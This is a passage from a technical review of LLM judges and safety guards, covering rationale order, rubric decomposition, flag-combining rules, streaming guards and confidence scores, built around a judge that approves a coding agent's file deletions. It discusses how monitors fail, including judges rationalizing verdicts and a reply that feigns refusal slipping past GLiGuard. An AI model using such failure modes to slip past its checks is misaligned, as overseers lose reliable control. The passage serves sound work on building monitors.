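Long reasoning also made the levels less reproducible. Thieffry and Martinc ran Qwen3.5-9B twice on the same 567 texts at temperature 0, with different hardware and context limits. The two runs disagreed on 11% of the texts when the prompt had no examples, and on 23% when it had one example per level. Tiny numerical differences probably changed a word early in the reasoning, which then changed the words after it.

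Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, tested older Qwen1.5 chat models of different sizes on five kinds of Chinese-language task, including topic classification and detecting an author's stance. Giving the reasoning before the answer made no difference for the model with 0.5 billion parameters, which scored only 24% either way. It raised average accuracy by 1.2 points at 7 billion parameters and 1.8 points at 32 billion.

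Even the largest model's score fell on one task, from 84.2% to 80.9% on reading comprehension that requires common sense. Shi and colleagues examined 400 cases in which a trained 7-billion-parameter model was right when it gave only a label but wrong when it reasoned first. Most of the errors came from misreading the text, and few from faulty logic. Their explanation is that these tasks usually depend on a few key phrases, while a model writing a rationale goes through the whole text and can misread something at every step.

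A rationale from the deletion judge could go wrong in the same way. It might correctly describe what the user asked for but wrongly describe a path in the command as a backup location. The decision to approve would follow logically from that error.

### Reasons that serve the verdict

Researchers use the term rationalization for a judge's plausible explanation that doesn't reflect what produced its verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested for rationalization by changing information that should be irrelevant. Five open-weight judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared two summaries of the same document. In most tests, one model had written both summaries as paraphrases with the same content, so the judges had no good reason to prefer either. The researchers attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older summarizing program.

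They tried three procedures. In the baseline, the judge gave a verdict and a short explanation. The second added a "structured reasoning" prompt with instructions to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the third, called Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first wrote notes on each criterion and supported them with quotes from the texts. It could not then change the notes, and had to base its scores and verdict on them alone.

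In one test, the judges first saw false labels, and the researchers then revealed the true ones. Baseline judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts even though the summaries stayed the same, and structured reasoning did no better. With locked notes, judges changed 5% to 22%. In another test, the researchers padded one summary with redundant text. The judges' explanations echoed this irrelevant cue in 30% to 55% of cases at baseline, 48% to 70% with structured reasoning, and 15% to 26% with locked notes.

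The output template for structured reasoning still puts the verdict before the explanation, so its poor results aren't evidence against writing reasons first. The judge received a list of things to consider but had nowhere to write about them before answering. Proof-Before-Preference puts the evidence first, but it also requires quotations, numerical scores and several steps, any of which could account for the improvement. Its judges also declared many more ties than the baseline. A tie was correct for most of these pairs, but this tendency would be less useful when one option is better.

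The labels didn't always have the expected effect. When the judges saw only false labels, the baseline verdicts barely moved toward the summary those labels favored. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals, so the smaller differences between procedures may be due to chance.

A rationale can also contradict the verdict. In *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?*, Ekekezie (2026) had six commercial models decide whether a grader had criticized a draft correctly. In one example, a patient who took 15 mg of a drug until six weeks ago now takes 20 mg, and the draft proposes 25 mg. The draft must also name the "previous dose" to return to if the patient has side effects. The right answer is 20 mg, the dose before the proposed change, but the "Previous Dose" field in the patient's record contains 15 mg.

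In 4,200 trials, the draft named the wrong value, and the grader objected and explained why. The models wrongly rejected the objection in 178 of these trials. A separate model read the rationales and judged that the models had stated the correct interpretation in all 178, then rejected it in favor of the field label in 176. In another condition, where the grader was right but didn't explain the point, the models mentioned the correct interpretation in their rationales for 61% of the 895 wrong verdicts.

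In a similar example about software versions, Gemini 3 Flash wrote that going back to the current version was "logically the correct action in a real-world deployment". It then agreed with the grader's mistaken claim that going back was an error in the draft.

This pattern could arise in either order. If the verdict comes first, the model may write the right interpretation too late to use it. If the rationale comes first, the model still follows the label after writing the right interpretation. Requiring the rationale first would prevent only the first kind of failure.

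Some of these contradictions came from the question itself. In nine of the ten examples where the grader gave no clear explanation, its analysis was muddled but its conclusion was right. In one such case, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed that the draft was wrong but called the grader incorrect because its argument was confused. A true-or-false field can't record both that the conclusion was right and that the argument was confused. The deletion judge could have the same problem if its prompt doesn't say whether "approve" means that the command is safe or that the user asked for it.

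Hidden reasoning had a large effect on accuracy in this test. Ekekezie averaged each model's accuracy on cases where the grader was right with its accuracy on cases where the grader was wrong, so a model that ignored the question would be expected to score 0.5. GPT-5.2 scored 0.156 with reasoning off and 0.942 at the highest setting. Gemini 3 Pro scored above 0.94 at every setting. These scores come from ten base examples of a single ambiguity, so they may not carry over to other kinds of judgment.

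### Why the experiments disagree

Lin's field and the rationale-first format in Zhang and colleagues' study both add reasons before a verdict, but only Lin's field clearly helped. Lin compared reasons with no reasons, whereas Zhang and colleagues compared two orders, but this doesn't fully explain the different results. Zhang and colleagues also tested verdicts without a rationale, and in their training experiments, judges that wrote a rationale first did better than judges that wrote none in seven of 16 comparisons, worse in eight and the same in one.

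The strength of the judge probably explains part of the disagreement. Lin tested commercial models that are far more capable than Qwen2.5-3B. In Zhang and colleagues' study, verdict-first judging had its clearest advantage with the weaker judge, and in Shi and colleagues' study, the average benefit of reasoning first grew with model size. But GPT-OSS-20B also differs from Qwen2.5-3B in that it always reasons to some extent before it answers, so this reasoning may have informed its verdict in all three formats.

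Tests that turned hidden reasoning on and off within GPT-5.2 and within Qwen3.5-9B show that it improves some judgments. They don't show whether it makes the order of the visible fields irrelevant. Results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggest that a visible reasoning field can still help, but nobody tested that model with the reasoning after the label. Finding out whether order matters would require testing the same model in both orders, with hidden reasoning on and off.

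Task difficulty is the hardest explanation to test with these results, because the studies that differ in difficulty also differ in their models and prompts, and none varied difficulty while comparing both orders. Checking whether an answer mentions the hospital may take a single step, while Lin's models had to apply unfamiliar definitions to the structure of an argument. GPT-3.5 fell to 2% on the last-letters task when it gave the answer before the reason, which shows how badly a verdict-first format can do when the task takes several steps.

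For the deletion judge, the evidence favors putting the reason first if the model is capable and does little or no hidden reasoning. The decision to delete depends on several facts, which makes it more like the tasks where writing reasons helped. With a very small judge, the developer should test both orders, because a bad reason could do more harm than no reason. In either case, the developer needs to check the order in the actual output, because marking the reason as optional can move it after the decision.

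### Guards that can't wait

Some judges have no time to write reasons first, such as streaming guards, which check a chatbot's reply while the chatbot is still writing it. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that checks after every sentence. The software buffers each sentence and shows it to the user only after the guard clears it. Meanwhile the chatbot writes the next sentence, so the user notices a delay only when checking takes longer than writing.

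In the SentGuard simulation, an average reply had 160 tokens in 16 chunks of about 10 tokens, and each check took 36 milliseconds. A chatbot that writes 160 tokens per second needs 62.5 milliseconds for each chunk, so every check except the last finishes while the chatbot is writing the next chunk. The total delay is therefore 36 milliseconds. If the chatbot had to stop and wait for each check, the delay would be 576 milliseconds.

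Writing a rationale before each verdict would make the guard too slow for this schedule. If the guard generated 100 tokens per second, a 50-token rationale would make each check take half a second. A chatbot writing 80 tokens per second finishes a chunk every eighth of a second, so the guard would fall further behind with each chunk and add more than five seconds to a reply that takes two seconds to write. If the verdict comes first, the software can act on it immediately, and the guard can write any explanation for the logs afterward without delaying a safe reply.

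The drawback of giving the verdict first is that the guard has to detect harm in a single step, without reasoning through ambiguous cases. Training can make up for some of this. When Shi and colleagues trained models specifically for their language tasks, giving the label directly worked better than reasoning first at every model size. With their best training method, the gap was 11.5 points for the smallest model and 3.7 for the largest.

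That method also trains an answer-first model on rationales without weakening its verdicts. A rationale has many more tokens than a label, so ordinary training on both mostly teaches the model to write rationales. At 7 billion parameters, training on labels followed by rationales gave 84.4% accuracy, compared with 88.5% for labels alone. Calculating the training error separately for labels and rationales and weighting them equally raised the accuracy of the model trained on both to 88.8%.

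Yu and colleagues report that SentGuard, a 4-billion-parameter model, caught an average of 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences across five benchmarks. It flagged 7.4% of safe replies at some point. On complete replies, its average F1 score, which accounts for both missed harms and false alarms, was 88.7%, compared with 86.1% for GPT-5.5 without special training. Fast verdicts can therefore be accurate when the task is to recognize harmful text.

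SentGuard can also answer "uncertain", which lets the software keep monitoring until another sentence arrives. The additional text partly substitutes for reasoning. The deletion judge can't wait for more evidence, because it receives the whole command at once and a deletion may be irreversible. But it can reason for a second or two before the command runs. Anthropic's two-stage check for its coding agent combines a fast verdict with slower reasoning.

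## Does splitting the judgment into criteria help?

A reason field leaves the judge free to choose what to reason about. If the deletion judge writes a sentence about disk space and never considers backups, putting the reason first won't save the files. The developer could instead ask narrower questions, such as whether the user named the directory and whether a copy exists, and combine the answers into a verdict. This is rubric decomposition, and it comes in several designs:

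| Design | The deletion judge's task | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | Decide whether the deletion is safe | 1 |
| Batched criteria | Answer five fixed questions in one JSON object | 1 |
| Separate criteria | Answer one of the five questions per call | 5 |
| Claim list | List the claims in the agent's proposal and check each one | usually 1 |

With criteria, the developer writes the list in advance. With a claim list, the judge writes a new one for every item.

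Safety researchers often put several criteria in one prompt. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had judges answer six yes-or-no questions about each chatbot reply, including whether it was safe, whether it refused and whether it gave warnings. A prompt in *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) tells the judge to assess independently whether an agent stayed within what the user authorized and whether its actions were safe in themselves, then give one score.

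### Listing what is there and listing what should be there

*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Xinran Zhang, 2026) compared judging from a list of claims with giving an overall verdict. The judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and labeled the candidate supported, partially supported or unsupported. A correct answer that left out part of the reference counted as partially supported.

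Each design used a single call. With the holistic prompt, the judge had to consider correctness, completeness and unsupported detail without breaking the answer into claims. The second prompt had the judge list the candidate's claims and check each against the reference. The third had it list the reference's claims and check whether the candidate covered each one. The fourth required both lists.

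The questions came from three datasets, 200 from each. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, ASQA has ambiguous questions whose full answers cover several readings, and QAMPARI has questions with many correct answers. Each question had two candidate answers, one of which copied the reference answer word for word. For TruthfulQA, the other was a wrong answer, usually a misconception. For ASQA and QAMPARI, it gave about half of the listed answers.

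The table shows the percentage of correct labels. The last column compares the total tokens per call with those of the holistic prompt.

| Dataset | What the judge lists | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite | Sonnet 4.6 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Nothing (holistic) | 97.0 | 96.8 | 93.0 | 94.5 | – |
| | Candidate's claims | 97.5 | 97.8 | 96.3 | 97.5 | −3% to −8% |
| | Reference's claims | 98.5 | 97.3 | 95.5 | – | −2% to −10% |
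| | Both | 98.0 | 98.0 | 96.8 | – | +18% to +29% |
| ASQA | Nothing (holistic) | 85.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 | 81.0 | – |
| | Candidate's claims | 77.8 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 71.5 | +16% to +19% |
| | Reference's claims | 97.5 | 93.3 | 86.8 | – | +28% to +29% |
| | Both | 90.0 | 80.3 | 75.5 | – | +71% to +74% |
| QAMPARI | Nothing (holistic) | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 99.5 | – |
| | Candidate's claims | 97.5 | 92.8 | 95.3 | 96.3 | +42% to +61% |
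| | Reference's claims | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.8 | – | +63% to +69% |
| | Both | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.3 | – | +112% to +146% |

On ASQA, listing the candidate's claims lowered accuracy by 7 to 16 points compared with the holistic prompt and used more tokens. Listing the reference's claims raised accuracy by 12.5 to 21 points.

One ASQA question asks when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started. The reference gives 28 July 1923 and adds that work on the arch began only in October 1928. The candidate gives only the 1923 date. When Opus 4.6 listed the candidate's claims, it had only that date to check, so it labeled the answer supported. A list of the reference's claims would include the arch, which the candidate doesn't mention. GPT-4.1 recognized 16% of the incomplete ASQA answers as incomplete when it listed the candidate's claims, 47% with the holistic prompt and 87% when it listed the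 reference's claims.

Listing the candidate's claims did slightly better than the holistic prompt on TruthfulQA, and the difference was statistically significant for Gemini Flash Lite and Sonnet 4.6. This may be because the bad answers in TruthfulQA contradict the reference, and a list of claims can expose a contradiction, though it can't show what the answer left out.

The verdicts may have changed because of the prompts' instructions and field names rather than the lists the models wrote. All of these prompts ask for the verdict as the first field, so a list could inform it only if the model wrote text before the JSON or reasoned in a hidden channel. In a smaller test on 50 ASQA items, Zhang kept the holistic instructions but used the field names from the candidate-claims prompt. Opus 4.6 fell from 88% to 80% and GPT-4.1 from 72% to 62%, close to the 78% and 58% they scored with the full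 candidate-claims prompt. The field names alone may account for much of the loss, though these drops are only four and five items.

### When the better design depends on the label

The correct labels in this experiment count any omission as a fault. Zhang labeled 60 of the items by hand and disagreed with the original labels on nine, all of them ASQA answers that were correct but incomplete. One gave the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment but left out its passage by Congress, which the reference included. Zhang considered that answer supported.

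Those nine items reversed the ranking. The table shows how many of the 60 each design got right:

| Judge | Labels | Candidate's claims | Holistic | Reference's claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | original | 53 | 55 | 59 |
| | by hand | 54 | 52 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | original | 49 | 50 | 56 |
| | by hand | 54 | 53 | 51 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | original | 48 | 50 | 55 |
| | by hand | 55 | 53 | 52 |

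The candidate-claims prompt beats the holistic one by only one or two items under the hand labels, which one person wrote, possibly after seeing the judges' verdicts. Even so, these labels show that a design can look best only because it matches the standard used to write the labels.

Checking against the reference can also be too strict. When Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote 100 new answers to ASQA questions, judges that listed the reference's claims accepted only 19% to 36% of them as complete. Nobody checked whether the answers were in fact complete, and some probably were not.

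The deletion judge has no reference answer, and the nearest equivalent is a list of what a safe deletion requires. If the judge instead lists the claims in the agent's proposal, it may confirm that `results_old` takes up 40 gigabytes and that the user wants disk space, but miss that nobody mentioned a backup. A fixed criterion such as "another copy of these files exists" would reveal that omission.

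But a checklist covers only the hazards it names. If no criterion includes checking whether another program is still writing to the directory, the deletion can pass every check and destroy an experiment in progress. The developer could add an open question, such as whether there is any other reason not to run the command, but none of these experiments tested that. A longer list isn't always better, since asking for both lists on ASQA gave worse results than asking only for a list of the reference's claims.

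### Checking claims in a working system

Listing a text's claims makes more sense when the judge is looking for false statements. The job site Indeed uses language models to check text that other models have written about job seekers. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) replaced broad questions with sub-checks inside a single call. For example, to assess whether the text's claims about a person were accurate, the judge extracted each claim, looked for evidence in the résumé, marked the claim as verified, fabricated or impossible to check, and then gave a verdict.

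GPT-4.1-mini judged about 476 texts on each question, and people had labeled the right answers. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| What the judge checks | Broad question | Sub-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the text makes claims about the person | 96.2 | 98.7 |
| Whether the résumé supports those claims | 80.5 | 88.1 |
| Whether the skills mentioned are relevant | 79.2 | 89.2 |
| Whether the text avoids overpromising | 95.8 | 96.0 |
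| Whether details match the source | 95.6 | 82.1 |
| Whether the text is logically plausible | 100 | 91.4 |

Sub-checks improved accuracy on the first four questions by 0.2 to 10 points but lowered it on the last two. Qi and colleagues attribute the drops to outdated labels, because the sub-checks applied stricter criteria than the people who had labeled the texts. They report that a review confirmed outdated labels for 67 samples. The two drops amount to about 105 more disagreements with the labels. If each of the 67 samples accounts for one, outdated labels explain about two thirds of these disagreements. The rest could be false alarms from stricter checks.

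Splitting the judgment may not explain all of the gains. The sub-checks told the judge what to look for and made it write more, while the broad prompt asked for a brief analysis. The same team also uses the written checks to estimate confidence in the verdict.

Fact-checking judges show a similar trade-off. Xu had them list the evidence for and against a claim in one call, then read that list and give a verdict in another. This roughly halved how often they called a claim with conflicting evidence simply supported or refuted. But GPT-5.6 Terra also mistook one-sided evidence for conflicting evidence more often, 20% of the time instead of 9%.

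### One call or many

Once the criteria are fixed, the developer can put them all in one call or give each a separate call. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches in their study of medical and scientific rubrics. Putting all the criteria in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings, with accuracy again measured against larger models' verdicts. It also made repeated calls agree less often in seven of the eight.

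The smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, also became more permissive. It gave credit to more of the answers that deserved it, but also to more that didn't. The share of criteria it marked "true" rose at every position in the list, most of all in the early and middle positions. If the rise came only from earlier "true" verdicts making later ones more likely, it should have been largest at the end. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less.

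A deletion judge with the same tendency would mark too many safety conditions as met, causing more false approvals. If the criteria named hazards instead ("this destroys the only copy"), a bias toward answering "true" would cause false blocks, while a bias toward favorable judgments would still cause false approvals. A developer can test both wordings to find out which bias a judge has.

Newer judge models seem to handle batched criteria better. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on nine sets of human-labeled items, including essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers. Batched and separate criteria gave equivalent accuracy in 16 of the 27 comparisons, meaning that a difference of more than five points was unlikely. Batching was significantly more accurate in two, by about six points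 each, and significantly less accurate in two, by about five. The other seven were inconclusive.

Judging each criterion in a separate call took 4.9 times as many requests as judging them all in one call, but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, mainly because the judge has to write a verdict and an explanation for every criterion either way. The extra cost is probably worth it for a small judge. For recent commercial models, neither approach was reliably better, so it makes sense for a developer to test both.

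### True or false, or a score out of ten

Zhang and colleagues compared judging each criterion as true or false with rating it from 0 to 10. Ratings raised the small judge's accuracy in three of four settings but lowered GPT-OSS-20B's in all four.

Those accuracies aren't directly comparable. A true-or-false verdict is either right or wrong, but a rating earns partial credit for being close. With both scores scaled to run from 0 to 1, the credit is

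$$1 - |\text{judge's score} - \text{reference score}|$$

A judge that gives 6 out of 10 when the reference is 4 gets 0.8, although the two scores fall on opposite sides of the midpoint. A judge that always answers 5 gets at least 0.5 every time. The measure of agreement between repeated calls gives partial credit in the same way, so the higher agreement for ratings in seven of eight settings may also come partly from this scoring.

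Ratings had a clearer advantage as training rewards. They produced the better model in 10 of 16 comparisons, and in 7 of 8 when GPT-OSS-20B was the judge. They also produce fewer ties between answers, which helps training but matters little to a judge that only approves or denies deletions. Such a judge would also need a cutoff for each rating, which true-or-false criteria don't require.

### Combining the answers

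Suppose the deletion judge has ten criteria, and the software blocks a command if any of them raises a flag. If criterion $k$ wrongly flags a share $f_k$ of harmless deletions and the errors are independent, the false block rate for all $K$ criteria is

$$1 - \prod_{k=1}^{K}(1-f_k)$$

If ten criteria each wrongly flag 2% of harmless deletions, and their errors are independent, at least one criterion will flag $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or 18%, of harmless deletions. To keep the total at 2%, each criterion could wrongly flag only about 0.2%. A single bad criterion can account for most of the total. If nine criteria wrongly flag 1% each and one wrongly flags 20%, the total is 27%.

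Requiring more flags reduces false blocks but can make the judge miss most harmful actions. Suppose each harmful deletion has one hazard, and the matching criterion catches it 80% of the time. The other nine criteria flag the deletion only by mistake, 2% of the time each, so few harmful deletions would get a second flag.

| Rule | Harmless deletions blocked | Harmful deletions approved |
|---|---|---|
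| One flag blocks | 18% | 17% |
| Two flags block | 1.6% | 86% |
| Three flags block | 0.1% | 99% |

The three-flag rule is the same as approving any deletion that passes at least 80% of the criteria, which includes almost every deletion with a single serious hazard.

A weighted sum can hide a hazard in the same way. Zhang and colleagues combine their criteria into a reward with

$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

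where $z_k$ is 1 if criterion $k$ is true and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is its weight, which is negative for undesirable features. They use this to train models, where a gradual score is useful. As a rule for blocking actions, it would be fragile. Suppose nine desirable features count one point each, destroying the only copy of a file counts −3, and the software approves anything that scores at least 0.7. A deletion with all nine desirable features that destroys the only copy scores 6/9, or 0.67, and the software blocks it. If someone later adds three more desirable features, such as "the command is correctly formatted", the same deletion scores 9/12, or 0.75, and goes through. Nobody changed the weight of the hazard.

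### When errors are not independent

The 18% depends on the criteria erring independently. The false block rate would be only 2% if all ten erred on the same harmless deletions, and 20% if no two ever erred on the same one.

False flags on criteria scored by the same judge are probably partly correlated. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay grading, reports an average correlation of 0.26 between a judge's scores on different criteria, after accounting for essay quality. This is the halo effect, in which a good or bad impression on one criterion affects the scores on others. The audit found no credible evidence that the effect was stronger in language models than in trained human graders. If false flags had the same correlation, the false block rate would be about 9% under a beta-binomial model, a standard model for correlated yes-or-no events. Hazard flags may be correlated differently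 from essay scores, so a developer should measure the combined false block rate directly on harmless commands.

Correlated errors also weaken the protection. If a judge wrongly answers that a backup exists, it may also answer that the deletion is reversible and that nobody will lose work, getting three criteria wrong at once.

A second check by a different model may not catch the first model's errors. Rao and Callison-Burch looked at the most confident errors of Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing text. On criteria with graded levels, three language models repeated 96% of those errors, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their errors were independent. People had also disagreed about many of these items, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable judgments.

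### Rules that can only make a verdict stricter

GLiGuard, a small safety classifier with 0.3 billion parameters, applies the one-flag rule (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026). It scores all its labels at once instead of generating text. It predicts whether a user's prompt is safe, which of 14 kinds of harm it involves, and which of 11 jailbreak strategies (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards) it uses. If the harm or jailbreak check finds anything other than "benign", a rule can change the verdict from safe to unsafe, but never the reverse.

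Adding such a rule can't increase false approvals and can't reduce false blocks. Whether it helps overall depends on how many of each it changes. The table shows F1 scores on five sets of prompts, with a column for each combination of checks that can block:

| Set of prompts | Safety only | Safety and harm | Safety and jailbreak | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 73.0 | 69.0 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
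| Aegis 2.0 | 85.7 | 85.2 | 84.5 | 84.4 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 93.4 | 97.7 | 95.6 | 98.7 |
| HarmBench | 95.8 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 99.3 |
| WildGuardTest | 87.4 | 87.5 | 87.3 | 87.4 |
| Average | 87.0 | 87.7 | 87.2 | 87.3 |

The harm check raised the average score on prompts by 0.7 points. The gains came from SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, where most prompts are clearly harmful, so stricter judging is unlikely to lower the score much. On OpenAI Moderation, which has more borderline prompts, the score fell by 4 points with the harm check and by 6 with all three checks. For chatbot replies, the harm check raised the score on one benchmark and lowered it on three, leaving the average unchanged at 82.7.

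Zaratiana and colleagues chose the combination of safety and harm because it had the best average on these same benchmarks, so the gain on new prompts may be smaller. The average also gives each benchmark equal weight. A coding agent proposes mostly harmless commands, so its developer would see more false blocks and less of the gain than the average suggests.

One GLiGuard rule works the other way, labeling a reply safe when the model detects that the chatbot refused the request, even if the safety check classified it as unsafe. A reply that opens with an apology and then gives the harmful instructions could pass if the model mistakes it for a refusal.

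### Criteria that can carry a veto

Splitting a judgment too finely separates facts that are dangerous only together. If any flag can block a deletion, each criterion has to be enough reason to block it. "No backup exists" is not enough, because it would block the deletion of a build cache that anyone can recreate. "This destroys data that nobody can recover" is a better criterion because it combines the two facts that matter.

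The rule also has to cover answers that are neither yes nor no. The shortened prompt that Qi and colleagues publish calls for "yes" if every claim is verified and "no" if any is fabricated, but doesn't specify a verdict when a claim can't be checked. This would be common for the deletion judge, because the request and the command often don't show whether a copy exists. If the schema allows "unknown" for that criterion, ordinary code can send the command to a person, and the developer can count how often this happens.

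Letting code compute the decision also prevents the model from flagging a hazard and then approving anyway. A judge that writes its own overall decision can weigh the criteria in ways that no list anticipates, but it can also find reasons to disregard a serious one. *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* addresses this in its prompt with the sentence "User authorization does not waive an independent safety duty." The model may not follow that instruction, whereas code applies its rule every time, though the decision can still be wrong if the model's answers on the criteria are wrong.

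## Can the confidence attached to a structured verdict be trusted?

A confidence score could help catch a judge's errors, but only if it tends to be lower when the judge is wrong. The developer of the deletion judge has five common ways to get one:

| Source of confidence | What the software does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Reads the probabilities of "approve" and "deny" in the decision field | Access to the probabilities |
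| Confidence field | Has the judge write a number or phrase in the JSON | A few extra tokens |
| Repeated sampling | Makes, say, ten calls and counts how many agree | Ten calls |
| P(True) | Shows the judge its verdict, asks whether it is correct, and reads the probability of "True" | A second call and access to the probabilities |
| Rationale | Checks how well the written reasons support the verdict | A rationale and usually some verdicts already marked right or wrong |

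### Scoring labels along a tree

The probability of a label with several tokens is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so labels that start with the same tokens share factors. In *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, Cook and Song (2026) therefore arrange the labels in a tree that branches where their tokens diverge.

Two of their labels for film reviews are "very positive" and "very negative". Suppose the model gives "very" a probability of 0.90 and, after "very", gives "positive" 0.55 and "negative" 0.45. The full labels then have probabilities of 0.90 × 0.55 = 0.495 and 0.90 × 0.45 = 0.405. A program that read only the first token would report 90% confidence, although the two opposite verdicts have similar probabilities.

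For a label $y$ with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ and a prompt $x$, the basic score and the resulting confidence are

$$s(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid x, t_{<i}) \qquad \text{conf}(y) = \frac{e^{s(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{s(y')}}$$

This drops the forbidden answers and rescales the rest, which is the faithful way to apply a schema. Cook and Song also test variations. Length normalization divides the score by the number of tokens, so that long labels don't score lower just because they have more tokens. Decision-only scoring adds up the scores of only the tokens where the tree branches. The probability tree rescales the options at each branch and multiplies the results, exactly as step-by-step masking does.

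The choice can matter. In the earlier example, the model gave "safe" a probability of 0.4 and "un" 0.5, but after "un" it continued to "unsafe" only one time in ten and otherwise to the forbidden "unclear". Leaving out the token that ends the answer, the rules give:

| Scoring rule | safe | unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Total probability | 89% | 11% |
| Length-normalized | 64% | 36% |
| Decision tokens only | 44% | 56% |
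| Probability tree | 44% | 56% |

The last two rules ignore the 0.1, because "safe" is the only continuation the tree allows after "un".

Cook and Song found that total probability and the probability tree had almost the same accuracy and discrimination on real data. Their prompts listed the allowed labels, and the models rarely produced anything else. Decision-only scoring performed about as well and needed 88% to 96% fewer steps on the three largest sets of labels. Length normalization was riskier because it can change which label scores highest. With JSON output, it lowered the average accuracy of one model, Gemma 4 E4B, from 0.715 to 0.508.

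### Confidence without a written rationale

Cook and Song tested eleven open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on tasks that did not involve judging risk. The models, which wrote no reasoning, sorted bank customers' questions into 77 categories, requests to a virtual assistant into 151, newsgroup posts into 20 and film reviews into 5. They also checked whether evidence supported a claim, refuted it or was insufficient.

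The table shows averages over the five tasks and nine of the models. It leaves out two small Llama models, which were much less accurate.

| Output and source of confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text, no confidence given | 0.724 | 0.500 | 0.276 | 0.276 |
| Plain text, ten samples | 0.724 | 0.569 | 0.254 | 0.255 |
| Plain text, P(True) | 0.724 | 0.741 | 0.227 | 0.235 |
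| Prompted JSON, no confidence given | 0.723 | 0.500 | 0.277 | 0.277 |
| Prompted JSON, percentage before label | 0.719 | 0.618 | 0.217 | 0.241 |
| Prompted JSON, percentage after label | 0.722 | 0.658 | 0.212 | 0.231 |
| Prompted JSON, phrase before label | 0.721 | 0.606 | 0.167 | 0.222 |
| Prompted JSON, phrase after label | 0.723 | 0.636 | 0.150 | 0.202 |
| Constrained plain label, token probability | 0.723 | 0.764 | 0.223 | 0.232 |
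| Constrained JSON, token probability | 0.715 | 0.762 | 0.222 | 0.234 |
| Constrained plain letter, token probability | 0.667 | 0.758 | 0.256 | 0.266 |
| Constrained JSON letter, token probability | 0.683 | 0.766 | 0.247 | 0.254 |

Accuracy was nearly the same with plain text, prompted JSON and constrained plain labels, and slightly lower with constrained JSON. Compared with prompted JSON, constrained JSON lowered Gemma 4 E2B's accuracy by two points but did not lower the accuracy of the two largest models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 32B.

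Replacing each label with a single letter lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points. With letters, the model has to both choose a category and match it to an arbitrary letter. The letters still discriminated well and needed only one step per item, so they might suit a developer who cares more about speed than accuracy.

Token probabilities separated right labels from wrong ones better than confidence fields did. Their AUROC was mostly between 0.74 and 0.77, compared with 0.59 to 0.66 for the fields, including versions with letters that the table leaves out. Repeated sampling did worse than both. At a temperature of 0.5, the models probably gave the same label in all ten calls for most items, which would give many items the same confidence score.

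The confidence phrases nevertheless had the lowest calibration error. Cook and Song converted the phrases, which ran from "not at all confident" to "completely confident", to five levels from 20% to 100%. "Very confident" became 80%, close to the models' average accuracy of 72%. Values near the average accuracy can lower calibration error without showing which answers are wrong, as the constant confidence of 0.7 did for the ten invented deletions.

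The confidence fields worked better after the label than before it. A model that writes its confidence first has to rate an answer it hasn't given yet.

Models also differ widely, which the averages don't show. With length-normalized decision-only scoring, Qwen3.5-9B reached an ECE of 0.053 and an AUROC of 0.793. On the same tasks, the commercial classifier Jev had an ECE of 0.086 and an AUROC of 0.801, and was about four points more accurate.

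### Why a rationale can spoil the token probability

Qi and colleagues got a very different result when they tested judges they had designed to check facts in separate steps. GPT-4.1-mini returned an analysis and a yes-or-no verdict in JSON on three public benchmarks for the accuracy of news summaries, general claims and scientific claims. Between 99.4% and 100% of the verdicts had a token probability above 0.999. These probabilities were no help in finding errors, with an AUROC of 0.37 on the summaries, 0.52 on the general claims and 0.51 on the scientific claims.

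They associate this saturation with structured JSON output, but Cook and Song's models also wrote JSON, and their token probabilities had an AUROC of about 0.76. Both studies tested Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-4B with hidden reasoning off. When the models gave only a label in constrained JSON, the AUROC was about 0.79 for the 9B model and about 0.78 for the 4B model. When they also wrote an analysis, the 9B model scored about 0.42 on both the summaries and the general claims, while the 4B model scored 0.37 on the summaries and 0.49 on the general claims. The tasks differ, but JSON alone can't explain those gaps.

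A likelier cause is the rationale. For a verdict $v$ and possible rationales $r$, the chance of the verdict over many calls is

$$p(v \mid x) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid x)\, p(v \mid x, r)$$

The token probability in a single call is only the last factor, $p(v \mid x, r)$. Suppose the deletion judge denies with probability 0.999 after writing about the missing backup, and approves with probability 0.999 after writing about disk space. The verdict then looks almost certain in every call, even though it depends on which reason the judge happened to write.

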